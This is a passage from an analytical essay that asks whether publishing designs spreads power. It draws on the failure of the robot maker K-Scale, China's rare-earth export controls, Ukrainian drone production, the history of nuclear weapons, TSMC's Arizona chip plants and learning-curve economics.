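Nico reports that Bolte thought the economics of each robot "don't make sense" without a lot of capital to cover the initial costs. Suppose moulds, test equipment and other factory set-up cost $5 million (an invented figure). A manufacturer that makes 200 robots would spend $25,000 per robot on set-up, nearly three times the K-Bot's price, while one that makes 100,000 would spend $50. The small manufacturer would therefore have much higher costs per robot even if both used the same plans.

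Rui Xu, who ran K-Scale's supply chain, gives a more detailed account in *6 lessons I learned watching a robotics startup die from the inside* (2026). He recalls that when he arrived, the company had no manufacturers, payment terms or quality checks, and he had to negotiate separately with several Chinese factories. Depending on the relationship with the factory, he writes, an actuator might meet its specification or be two millimetres off, and a unit might cost $800 or $2,400. He concludes that a company has to build its own manufacturing capability and cannot buy it as a service.

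Xu also blames K-Scale's own decisions, including his, although he might be expected to stress the part of the business he ran. The team spent months getting the robot to walk properly while its chance to raise money passed, and it kept promising manufacturers dates that it couldn't meet. It argued at length about whether to fit metal stops that keep a joint from destroying itself, because some people thought the AI should learn the limits. A better-run company with the same plans and $4 million might have survived.

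K-Scale is therefore a weak test of whether an open robot company can succeed, but its history is evidence against the idea that people who have the knowledge can act on it. The K-Bot's designers knew it as well as anyone, yet they still needed suppliers, practice and money, which the next builder can't get from the free files.

Unitree's path was almost the reverse. In August 2026, it became the first humanoid maker to list on China's domestic stock market, which gave it access to a lot of capital (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026). Casado and Neuberger note that it already sold a humanoid for $5,900 in 2025. That was about two-thirds of the K-Bot's price. A K-Bot owner would have had much more freedom to inspect and change the machine, but Unitree has done more to get humanoids to people.

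### China's magnet controls and Optimus

In early April 2025, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements and of magnets containing them. Adamas Intelligence (2025), a firm that studies these materials, describes the rules as a response to American tariffs. Later that month, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the "magnet issue" had affected production of Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025).

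Rare-earth magnets matter because a motor in a robot's arm has to be strong but small. According to Fortune, Musk said Optimus needs them so that its motors won't overheat or break in a small space. A motor without them can work, but it is usually bigger and heavier for the same force, and the shoulder has to move the extra weight.

Tesla had its own designs, a great deal of money and some of the world's largest factories. Publishing every robot design would not have helped it get the magnets. Their price hardly mattered either, which fits Akimitsu's general argument about cheap inputs. Musk also said that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. The licence thus gave Chinese officials some say over what an American company's robots were used for, as well as how many it could build.

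Bloomberg expected delays of weeks, while a Shanghai lawyer cited in Fortune expected licences for shipments to the United States to take at least six months. The dispute then became part of wider trade negotiations. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley* notes that President Trump announced a deal on rare earths. In October 2025, China announced much broader controls, then suspended them for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping. The April licensing rules stayed in force, although China began granting some exporters longer-lasting general licences.

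China could interrupt Tesla's supply, but it also wanted lower tariffs and relief from American restrictions, and it eased some of the pressure in return. A country that depends on a foreign chokepoint is safer if it has something the other side needs. Tesla did not cut its ties with China. Counterpoint Research reports that the main suppliers for the next Optimus are expanding in China and abroad.

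### The price of avoiding Chinese parts

Morgan Stanley estimates that parts for a humanoid robot cost about $46,000 in 2025 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them. These figures come second-hand from an investment newsletter, *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026), and no manufacturer has confirmed them with its accounts, but both lie within McKinsey's range. Counterpoint Research puts the manufacturing cost of the next Optimus, which uses many Chinese parts, at over $60,000 in late 2026.

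If the bank's estimates are about right, $1 billion buys the parts for roughly 21,700 robots with Chinese suppliers but only 7,700 without them. Avoiding Chinese suppliers therefore cuts the number of robots a given budget can produce by almost two-thirds, however good the design is.

An American warehouse probably couldn't afford the more expensive robot if its competitors used the cheaper one. An army might be able to, since governments often pay a high price for weapons whose supply a rival cannot cut off. Dependence on China would then be a serious problem, but a country could escape it by paying the higher price.

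But that estimate is for one robot. If manufacturers suddenly ordered non-Chinese parts for a million robots, there would be far too few magnets, and the price would rise far above the estimate until someone built more plants. Casado and Neuberger are hopeful that the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea could together supply almost an entire robot. They also give Sony as an example of how hard it is to leave China out. The Japanese company is the leading maker of the image sensors in cameras, but these sensors depend on rare earths that Chinese firms refine and on lenses from China's Sunny Optical.

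China is stronger in some parts of the robotics industry than in others. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* says that Chinese suppliers are still working to close a "precision gap" in their components and that some of the leading designers are in the United States. However, it says China could catch up once mass production begins.

### A few firms or one country

Akimitsu's index of squared market shares is much higher when calculated by country than by company. AgiBot had 44% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 and Unitree about 31%, so the two firms alone contribute about 2,900 points, which is already above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. If China counts as a single seller with 97%, the index is at least 9,400, close to the level for a complete monopoly.

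No firm's lead over the others looks secure. The six largest robot makers of 2025 were all Chinese, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), and Casado and Neuberger describe a market where new firms constantly enter and weak ones soon fail. If AgiBot doubled its prices, a customer could buy from Unitree, UBTECH or a newer company instead. The market is also so young that one big order can change the ranking.

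Fortune (2025) reports that in April 2025 Musk said Tesla was first in humanoids but worried that Chinese companies would take the rest of the top ten. His claim about Tesla is hard to reconcile with Omdia's figures for that year, which show Tesla shipping far fewer humanoids than the Chinese leaders.

Competition between Chinese firms serves foreign buyers well as long as the Chinese government lets those firms sell. It doesn't protect buyers if the government stops all the firms at once, as it did with magnets through a single licensing system that covered every exporter. The chokepoint in humanoid manufacturing is therefore mainly political. Because it comes from China's control over many companies, and much less from any one company's market power, adding more Chinese robot makers would hardly change it.

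The Chinese government has reasons not to use this power often. China exported robots worth 11.3 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion) to 148 countries in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Every embargo costs Chinese firms sales and gives foreign governments a reason to pay for their own plants. These reasons are strong in a trade dispute but would matter much less if China's leaders thought they were about to fight a war.

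### Converting car and electronics plants

A country without a humanoid industry may still have much of what it needs to build one. Electric cars use motors, power electronics, magnets and bearings that resemble those in robots. Battery cells, cameras and standard bearings are available in large quantities, and McKinsey thinks they need only minor changes for use in humanoids. Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States have big car industries. China does too, and its electric-car industry is one source of its lead in humanoids.

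Some manufacturers have begun to move into humanoid robots. McKinsey describes a large car-parts supplier that had no humanoid business and became an important maker of actuators in under two years, and signed three partnerships within five months. Bosch, a German car-parts maker, has agreed to supply parts and make motors with the robot company Neura. Jabil, which makes electronics for other brands, now builds humanoids for Apptronik, an American start-up. Apptronik can therefore pay Jabil for some of the manufacturing capacity that K-Scale had to arrange for itself.

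These examples support Jeremy Howard's hope that outsiders can put existing equipment to a new use, though he had gaming computers in mind. But a car plant is equipped to assemble large machines, and switching it to a new product doesn't equip it to make precision gears. McKinsey finds that six-axis force sensors, which measure pushes and twists in every direction, benefit little from car manufacturing because the capacity to calibrate them precisely is scarce.

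Tesla's plan for 20,000 robots a week, at 78 actuators per robot, would require about 81 million actuators a year, not far short of the number of cars and trucks made worldwide. Most would be small units for the hands, and car-parts factories could make many of their motors. For the joints that carry the robot's weight, robot makers would still compete for gears and screws from the same few suppliers.

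Designers can avoid some of these parts if they accept a less capable machine. A robot on wheels needs no knees, and one that sorts parcels doesn't need delicate fingers. Small drones avoid most of the costly gears. A government that needed robots quickly would probably convert its car plants to build something simpler than Optimus. A published design that used only parts its factories already made could then be more useful than plans for the best humanoid, although the government would still have to obtain the magnets.

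## Weapons whose designs are public: printed guns, drones and nuclear bombs

Weapons have a longer record than humanoid robots of what happens once everyone has the plans for a powerful machine. Anyone can download designs for some guns and small drones, and the main ideas behind the atomic bomb have been public since the 1940s. If knowledge is what matters, all three should have spread widely. If Orwell was right that power becomes more concentrated as weapons become more expensive, the guns should have spread furthest and the bombs least.

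### Printed guns

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a group led by a Texan law student named Cody Wilson, published files for a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the US State Department told the group to take them down. By then, other websites had copies. The pistol fired a single shot, which could break it, so few people had much use for one.

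Later designs were far better. In 2020 a German who called himself JStark released the FGC-9, a short rifle that fires once for each pull of the trigger. He designed it for people in countries with strict gun laws, and he avoided parts that European law controls. A suitable printer and the materials each cost a few hundred dollars, and an amateur needs perhaps two weeks to make the gun.

After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, some resistance fighters made FGC-9s because they could get few other guns. Reports describe fighters using them in ambushes, then replacing them with factory-made rifles they had captured or bought. In 2022 a republican paramilitary group in Northern Ireland paraded with what appeared to be FGC-9s. In 2019 an attacker in Halle, Germany, killed two people with home-made guns, some of which had printed parts, although the guns jammed repeatedly. In December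 2024, American police said that the pistol they found on the man accused of shooting the insurance executive Brian Thompson appeared to be partly printed.

Printed guns are the best support for the premise that people who have the knowledge can act on it. Governments can't recall the files, and the only equipment required fits on a desk. Ammunition is the main item still scarce, and it mostly comes from factories. But printed guns are most useful to someone who needs only one, and they have done little to balance power between citizens and governments. Myanmar's army had jets and artillery, which nobody can print, and its opponents preferred ordinary rifles as soon as they could get them.

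### Attacks that need little plant

Computer attacks need even less equipment. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that apparently came from the US National Security Agency. A month later, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a repair in March that protected computers against that tool, but the attack succeeded because so many organisations had not yet installed it. Public knowledge helped both attackers and defenders, and neither needed a factory.

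Biological weapons also need little industrial equipment compared with nuclear ones. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on an internet forum, classes them as limited mainly by expertise rather than by materials and industry, because even a group without state backing could afford the laboratory.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. It had trained scientists, a purpose-built chemical plant, access to the published science and, according to a 1995 US Senate staff report, about $1 billion in assets. Its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons harmed nobody, as far as investigators could tell, because it never produced a lethal form of either. The cult did make sarin, a nerve agent, and killed eight people with it in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The subway sarin was impure, which probably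 saved many lives.

Money and published knowledge were therefore not enough, because the cult lacked skill. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a study published in 2011 and found that the cult had an easier time with chemical weapons than with biological ones. A better-run group might have got further, since Aum's leader was erratic and its scientists had to work in secret among people who could not check their results.

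*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that a sufficiently capable AI could supply the missing expertise. If so, publishing such a model would spread expertise that papers and textbooks do not. The essay may overestimate how much written answers can help someone with no laboratory experience. But the concern is greater here than with robots, because an attacker who gained the skill would not have to wait for a factory.

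### Small drones in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine use the first-person-view (FPV) drone more than any other weapon. It is a small aircraft whose pilot wears a headset showing live video from its camera. Most FPV drones carry explosives and fly into their target. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, puts the price at $300 to $400 each.

Hardly anything about the basic design is secret. Hobbyists had raced similar drones for years, using software that anyone may download and change. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, describes how Ukrainians modified one of these programs, ExpressLRS, so that their radio links would work on more frequencies and be harder to jam. Supporters of openness promise this kind of benefit. Because soldiers had the code, they could change the software themselves without having to persuade a foreign company that the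 change was urgent.

Ukraine's production of FPV drones grew from between 3,000 and 5,000 in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts production of all types of drones at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. The 7 million in its headline was the Defence Ministry's plan for 2026.

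Some figures for 2026 are higher. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) quotes a soldier and former member of parliament who expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone. President Volodymyr Zelensky has said "We make 10 million", according to TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. Some of these figures are probably estimates of what the factories could make if they had the orders. In a study for Kyiv's Snake Island Institute, Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million a year for that capacity.

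The same study counts more than 900 companies in the unmanned-systems industry, which had several dozen makers in 2022. Volunteers also assemble FPV drones at home from parts they order online. Military workshops near the front swap radio modules, test different controllers and adapt the drones every week to Russian jamming. According to a speaker in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, 99% of Ukraine's drones arrived fully assembled from China at the start of the war, and 99% now go through final assembly in Ukraine.

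The critics' reply fails at the assembly stage. Workshops were cheap, and Ukraine soon had more of them than it could keep busy. OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, estimated that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500. Because workshops had spare capacity, a shortage of money was a large part of the reason for the gap.

Russia also makes drones in very large numbers, but nobody outside the country seems to know how many. Ukrainian intelligence estimates 1.2 to 1.8 million a year, according to TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world*. TSN's *Китай завдав несподіваного удару по виробництву "Шахедів" у РФ* reports a Ukrainian forecast, passed on by the European Union's defence commissioner, that Russia would use about 10 million in 2026 and 20 million in 2027. The Ukrainian aviation expert Valeriy Romanenko called the 20 million figure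 "absolutely unrealistic" in Fakti.bg's *Expert forecasts how many Russian attack drones will target Ukraine in 2027*. He added that Russian FPV drones are hard to count because people assemble them at scattered sites and warehouses.

Russia's long-range Geran drones are easier to count, since the Alabuga complex in Tatarstan assembles them. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in August 2026 that Russia was making about 3,000 jet-powered Gerans and 2,800 of the older propeller-driven type each month, according to LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026). That is roughly 190 a day, so an attack with 600 drones uses about three days' output. Russia saves drones between its largest attacks. Production of big drones is also easier to disrupt than scattered assembly, because the enemy knows which plant to bomb.

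### Where the parts come from

The Ukrainian share is smaller for parts that are harder to make. The percentages in this table are rough because Savchii and colleagues based them on manufacturers' self-reports from late 2025.

| Part | Share made in Ukraine | What its makers still import |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | 85% | Carbon fibre, mostly from China |
| Control radio | 70% | Chips and circuit boards, many of them Chinese |
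| Analogue video transmitter | 55% | The same |
| Flight electronics | 25% | Circuit boards, mostly Chinese, and chips |
| Thermal camera | 14% | Sensors and lenses |
| Electric motor | 12% | Magnets and bearings, almost all Chinese |

Ukrainian firms also assemble battery packs, but most of the cells inside them are Chinese.

Since 2024, Ukraine has been shifting towards local production of drone parts. The news agency AP's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal*, from October 2026, reports that the share of Ukraine's imported drone parts coming directly from China fell from nearly 90% at the beginning of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026. Vyriy, a large drone maker, told AP that it once bought nearly 90% of its components from China and now gets 70% to 80% from Ukraine. Kyiv Post puts the Chinese share of all components in 2025 at about 38%.

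All these figures understate Ukraine's dependence on Chinese parts. AP notes that many parts listed as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China and only passed through those countries. A motor wound in Ukraine with Chinese magnets may also count as Ukrainian. A dozen manufacturers told AP that magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells still came largely from China.

An executive at TAF Industries, another big drone maker, told AP that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60% and cut production by a similar amount. With a fixed budget, a 60% rise in costs would by itself cut production by 37.5% (1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.625). If the executive's second figure is right, the rest of the loss would have to come from parts that Western factories can't supply in sufficient numbers at any price.

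Thermal sensors, which detect body heat in the dark, are an example. Ukrainian firms design the cameras and write their software but import the sensors. An executive at the camera maker Odd Systems told AP that Europe produces about 600,000 sensors a year, while Ukraine needs about 4 million. *Ukraine uses up Europe's yearly supply of thermal sensors* (Zoria, 2026) reports in its headline that the supply lasts Ukraine about five months, which would mean it uses around 1.4 million a year. On either estimate, Europe's plants are far too small. Two Ukrainian firms now plan to build their own plants in the West.

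New suppliers struggle to start even when they know how to make the part. Savchii and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which drone makers won't place large orders with a firm that has little capacity, and the firm can't pay for more capacity without large orders. One manufacturer had invested $700,000 in a product and received a state grant of $25,000. Suppliers of humanoid actuators face a similar problem.

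### China's export limits

China has tightened its controls on drones and their parts several times since 2023. Ukrainian firms can no longer buy some motors, cameras and long-range civilian drones directly from Chinese companies. They still get them through intermediaries in other countries, with delays and at higher prices.

One case shows why parts get past the controls. Vyriy found advanced antennas on a captured Russian drone and traced them to a Chinese supplier. The supplier, which had developed the antennas for Russia, first refused to sell Vyriy any, then agreed to sell several hundred if Vyriy kept the deal quiet. China has many small electronics firms that want customers, and antennas are easy to ship through a third country. Buyers of the most advanced chipmaking machines can't get around controls this way, because ASML is the only maker and knows where each machine goes.

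China's new export licensing rules took effect on 18 November 2026. *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones* (Rushton, 2026) reports that they cover the engines in Russia's jet-powered Geran drones. According to TSN, they also cover the technology for making drone engines and some powerful electric motors and radios. But they leave out many navigation modules, antennas and microchips that Ukrainian analysts have found in Russian weapons. Romanenko expects the rules to give China a legal means of pressure without cutting Russia off.

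Russia evades American controls too. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*, reports that 76 of the 98 foreign components identified in a Geran-4 shot down in August 2026 were American. Some of the parts in the new drones dated from late 2025 or early 2026, years after the United States began trying to stop such sales. So a country can dominate the supply of a cheap, common part and still fail to keep it from an enemy.

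This weakens the critics' claim that whoever owns the factories decides who gets machines. China influences how many drones each side has and what they cost, but it hasn't chosen to stop either side, and its exporters would probably undermine a ban on common parts. China has more power when parts are scarcer. The Odd Systems executive told AP that if China stopped supplying Ukraine, "we are blinded".

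### Who gained power from the drones

The war did spread power in one important way. Ukraine was short of artillery shells, but it could use public designs and ordinary electronics to make drones by the million. AP credits the drones with helping Ukraine fight a much larger enemy to a stalemate. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones. Ukraine has an interest in reporting a high figure, but few observers doubt that the drones matter a great deal.

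However, the power went to a state. A brigade needs 2,500 FPV drones each month, which cost $875,000 at $350 each. OSW reports that Ukraine's 2025 budget set aside about $18.5 billion for drones made in the country. A citizen can build one drone at home, but she can't keep a brigade supplied without a government's money. In this respect the drone resembles Orwell's rifle, which helped small nations fight large ones.

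Ukraine's dispersed drone makers also do more than assemble parts from a concentrated supply. They now make most of their own airframes and radios, and soldiers' changes to the drones have been valuable. But they still depend on a concentrated supply of magnets, battery cells and thermal sensors. Russia depends on Chinese factories even more than Ukraine does, according to experts AP consulted, although it has less reason to fear that China will favour the other side. Zelensky said the Chinese are "slightly" on Russia's side and added that "for a country as large as China, 'slightly' means a lot".

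Neither army has had to fight China, which makes the parts. If China were at war, it could keep everything its factories produce and would have a strong reason to stop smuggling. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, warns that the United States could not then mass-produce drones without alternatives to Chinese components, and that those alternatives don't yet exist. Euromaidan Press, citing Bloomberg, puts American output at 100,000 combat drones a year. Steckler says Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, so a year of American output would last about eleven days at that rate.

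### Nuclear bombs

In 1964, the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how much a country without the bomb could work out from public sources. It gave the job to physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew no weapons secrets. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. They had to design a bomb powerful enough to be militarily useful. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test in writing, and laboratory staff with access to secret data sent back the likely result.

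By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. An official later told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built the bomb, and the experiment assumed that their imaginary country had good machinists and explosives experts. Even so, the experiment showed that secrecy about the basic design was already a weak barrier in the 1960s.

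The physicists had no plutonium and weren't required to make any. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a plant that separates it from the used fuel. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the form a bomb needs, and concentrating that form takes another specialised plant. Governments guard existing stocks, and international inspectors look for attempts to make more.

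The wartime American project shows how the costs compare. In *Atomic Audit* (1998), Stephen Schwartz and colleagues put its spending at about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. The sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, took more than 80% of that. Los Alamos, which designed and assembled the bombs, took about 4%. A spy who gave another country the finished design would have saved it a good deal of time but little of the expense. (Some of the spending on the plants went on learning how to build them, so knowledge could save more than 4% if it covered the plants as well.)

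Eight decades after Hiroshima, only nine countries are known or believed to have nuclear weapons. Cost doesn't fully explain this. Germany and Japan could probably have built them long ago, but they signed a treaty against doing so and rely on American protection. North Korea built them despite being poor, which shows that a government willing to spend heavily for years can do it, but as far as anyone knows, no private group has come close.

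### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gives a more careful account than Orwell's. He argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Money matters less when civilian industry already makes most of the technology. Reorganising is harder for forces with old habits, a narrow idea of their job and little practice in experimenting.

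Nuclear weapons, on his account, required a lot of money but relatively little reorganisation. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both, and very few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet some long-established armed groups, including the Provisional IRA, never adopted it, while newer groups did so quickly. So a method can be cheap and well known without spreading to organisations that don't want to change.

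The drone war mostly supports him. FPV drones were cheap and came from civilian industry, so by his theory they should have spread fast. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, reports that even Ukraine's leaders resisted them at first because they seemed crude, but changed their minds under pressure from the front. The United States was under less pressure and had much more money. Its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of drones within two years. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades costing about $100,000 each. Officials who worked on it blamed the contracting rules and a selection committee drawn from several services. Parts were also a problem, because American weapons makers can't use cheap Chinese ones.

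Andrea and Mauro Gilli doubted that drones would spread easily. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they distinguished building a drone that works in combat from using it, which takes trained crews, communications, intelligence and maintenance. They found that even the United States, Britain, France and Germany had struggled to produce or adopt various advanced types. In a 2019 article on China, they argued that modern weapons have become so complex that stolen plans and reverse engineering help imitators much less than they once did.

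Poorer countries now make drones by the million, although that work could be read as predicting that drones would stay with rich countries. The most common type is good enough to change how both armies move. Simple weapons can also be copied quickly. Russia makes Iran's Shahed as the Geran, and the American company SpektreWorks reverse-engineered it. According to Steckler, the company may have had as few as fifteen employees. It won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and its version was flying in combat less than a year later.

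But the Gillis were writing about advanced drones, and their claims about these have proved much more accurate. Tollast writes that FPV drones typically succeed about 30% of the time and that poor training can make this far lower. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. One Ukrainian firm sells such guidance for $300 per drone. Even so, every system still needs at least one human pilot, and the technology that lets groups of drones coordinate themselves is immature. For now, a small group with a warehouse full of drones would need a great many pilots willing to obey it. With reliable autonomy, it could use as many drones as it could build and supply.

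### Cheap harm and mass production

The help that a published design gives depends on how many machines its user needs. Suppose a useful drone costs $1 million to design (an invented figure) and $350 to build. Publication saves the user the first cost and leaves the second:

share of the cost saved = design cost ÷ (design cost + number of drones × cost of each)

Publication saves 99.97% of the cost for someone who wants a single drone, but less than 0.3% for an army that wants a million. The formula leaves out skill, which Aum lacked, and assumes that parts are for sale, but it explains why a free design can help one person much more than an army.

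Publication therefore helps people most in doing harm that needs few or no machines, such as a shooting or a computer attack. It would help with a biological attack to the extent that it taught the missing skill. It helps least with anything that takes sustained production, including ruling a country by force and, in many cases, resisting someone who does. This weakens the claim that public knowledge prevents domination. A murderer with a printed gun doesn't check the power of an army, and stopping him may give a government reasons to watch everyone more closely.

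Some exceptions help defenders, including software repairs. A cheap drone can also destroy a tank worth thousands of times as much, so a defender may not have to match the attacker's spending, though greater numbers may not be enough to win. Ukraine benefited from that difference in cost, but it also had billions of dollars to spend and foreign manufacturers still willing to sell to it. People resisting their own government could download the same designs, but they would probably have neither that much money nor foreign suppliers.

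## Whether those who have the knowledge can build the factories in time

Countries and companies can build factories they lack, as Ukraine did for drones and a Chinese newcomer did for precision gears. If latecomers can always do this, concentrated factories are only a temporary problem. The time they need depends largely on how much skill they must rediscover for themselves, and whether they finish soon enough depends on how fast the leader grows.

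### Skill that stays in the plant

The formula output = A × K separates knowledge (A) from factories (K) and relies on the assumption that publication can copy all of A. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese industry, gives reasons to doubt this in his essay *How Technology Grows* (2018) and his book *Breakneck* (2025). He divides technology into tools, written instructions and process knowledge, which is the practical skill of the people who do the work. A novice cook with a good kitchen and a detailed recipe may still ruin dinner because he lacks process knowledge. On this view, what the staff know is part of the factory. An army that captured a chip plant would have the machines, but it couldn't make many chips if the engineers had fled.

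The best-documented evidence comes from nuclear weapons. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that building a bomb depends on skills that can't be passed on through documents alone. If so, a country that copies a bomb should need about as long as the country that invented it. The dates below come from the book version of their study, MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

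| Country | Start of development | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |

The Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to copy the American atomic bomb than the Americans had taken to build it. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Stalin gave the work top priority. Britain had scientists who had helped to build the original. Its first plan for its atomic research establishment allowed for fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. American officials said that China later gave Pakistan a complete bomb design, which Pakistan still needed several years to master.

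Iraq still had no nuclear bomb after some fifteen years of trying, even though it had bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies before 1991 and had thoroughly collected the published science. MacKenzie reports that a lack of skilled people held it back. An Israeli air raid also destroyed its reactor in 1981, so the lack of skill was only part of the reason.

The dates can't show how much of the delay came from missing skill, because every country in the table also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and some had far less money than the United States. Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, is a better case because its staff could use existing American material and read the first laboratory's documents. It opened in September 1952 and had no successful test until March 1955. But Livermore deliberately tried new designs, so its early failures don't prove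 that it couldn't have copied an old one.

Some facts count against a strong version of the theory. The other countries' first tests all seem to have worked. Four countries followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them did it faster. Copying also saved effort, because later countries knew which approaches worked and could ignore the rest. In the Nth Country Experiment, a few newly qualified physicists produced a credible bomb design on paper, so practical skill seems to matter most in turning a design into a working product.

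Even the original maker of a material can forget how to make it. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported trouble restarting production of Fogbank, a secret material in an American warhead. The government had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and nearly all the experts had left. According to Los Alamos, engineers eventually found that the old process had relied on an impurity that their cleaner modern ingredients lacked. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have recorded its role.

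### TSMC in Arizona

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has been building plants near Phoenix, Arizona, since 2021. It has the plans, the practical skill, willing customers and plenty of money, so the project gives some idea of how fast anyone can build an advanced chip plant in a new country.

TSMC announced the first plant in 2020 as a $12 billion investment and began volume production there about four and a half years later, in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). In 2023, TSMC had postponed the start of production because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan.

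| Plant | Stage reached by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| First | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | Building complete; production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Under construction since April 2025; equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation |
| Fifth | Ground broken on 4 December 2026; no production date |

TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July 2026 that the first Arizona plant's yield, the share of its chips that work, was "as good as" that of the flagship plant in Taiwan (The Korea Times, *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips*, 2026). Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the plant now contributes to profits. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that those 100 million chips go to Apple. A company can therefore transfer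 its skill overseas, at least when it sends its own people.

It is not clear that practice has made construction much faster. TSMC announced the second plant in December 2022 and plans to start mass production there in the second half of 2027, so it will have taken almost five years too. Some of that time was by choice. The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports that the company had planned to start production in 2028 and moved the date forward because American customers wanted chips sooner.

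Almost no one can afford to build these factories. TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, or about $20 billion each on average. President Trump said $365 billion at the December ceremony, but the company corrected him, according to People News' *台積電赴美新局》川普喊3650億美元、首批1.4奈米美製 台積電揭真實布局*. The US government has contributed up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans. Huang said the company was also short of construction workers and infrastructure, which more money can't supply immediately.

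Arizona also remains behind Taiwan. When the first plant began making 4-nanometre chips, TSMC's Taiwanese plants had already been making the next generation for two years. Huang says that a new process has to start in Taiwan, because researchers and production staff must work closely together, and can move abroad once it is stable. This explanation fits Wang's account, but it is also politically convenient for TSMC. *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a 2025 Taiwanese law forbids the company to take its most advanced process overseas. The finished Arizona site will have only about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積美國亞利桑那州擴廠 AI產業納美國國安戰略*.

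An outsider would find it harder. China's SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, but in 2017 it hired Liang Mong-song, a former head of research at TSMC who had also worked for Samsung. By 2022 it was making chips of roughly the type TSMC had introduced in 2018, though nobody had published TSMC's methods. A few experienced people may have helped SMIC more than a complete set of drawings would have.

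### The learning curve

The American engineer T. P. Wright noticed in 1936 that aircraft became cheaper to build in a regular way as a factory made more of them. On a typical *learning curve*, the cost of a unit falls by 20% each time the total number ever made doubles:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−0.322)

If the cost of making a robot falls by 20% each time a maker doubles the total number it has made, a maker with 100 times its rival's experience is 6.64 doublings ahead. Its cost per robot is therefore 0.8^6.64, or about 23%, of the rival's. If the leader has made 100,000 robots and can build the next one for $20,000, a rival that has made 1,000 must spend about $88,000 to build its next one, although both use the same plans.

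The rival can still catch up if someone covers its losses. If it sells its robots at the leader's price of $20,000, it loses about $68,000 on the next robot and less on each one after that. By the time it has made 100,000, it has lost about $840 million in total. A medium-sized country could afford to cover that loss to avoid depending on a foreign supplier, but K-Scale, which raised $4 million, could not. The total loss is higher if the leader keeps building and its own costs keep falling.

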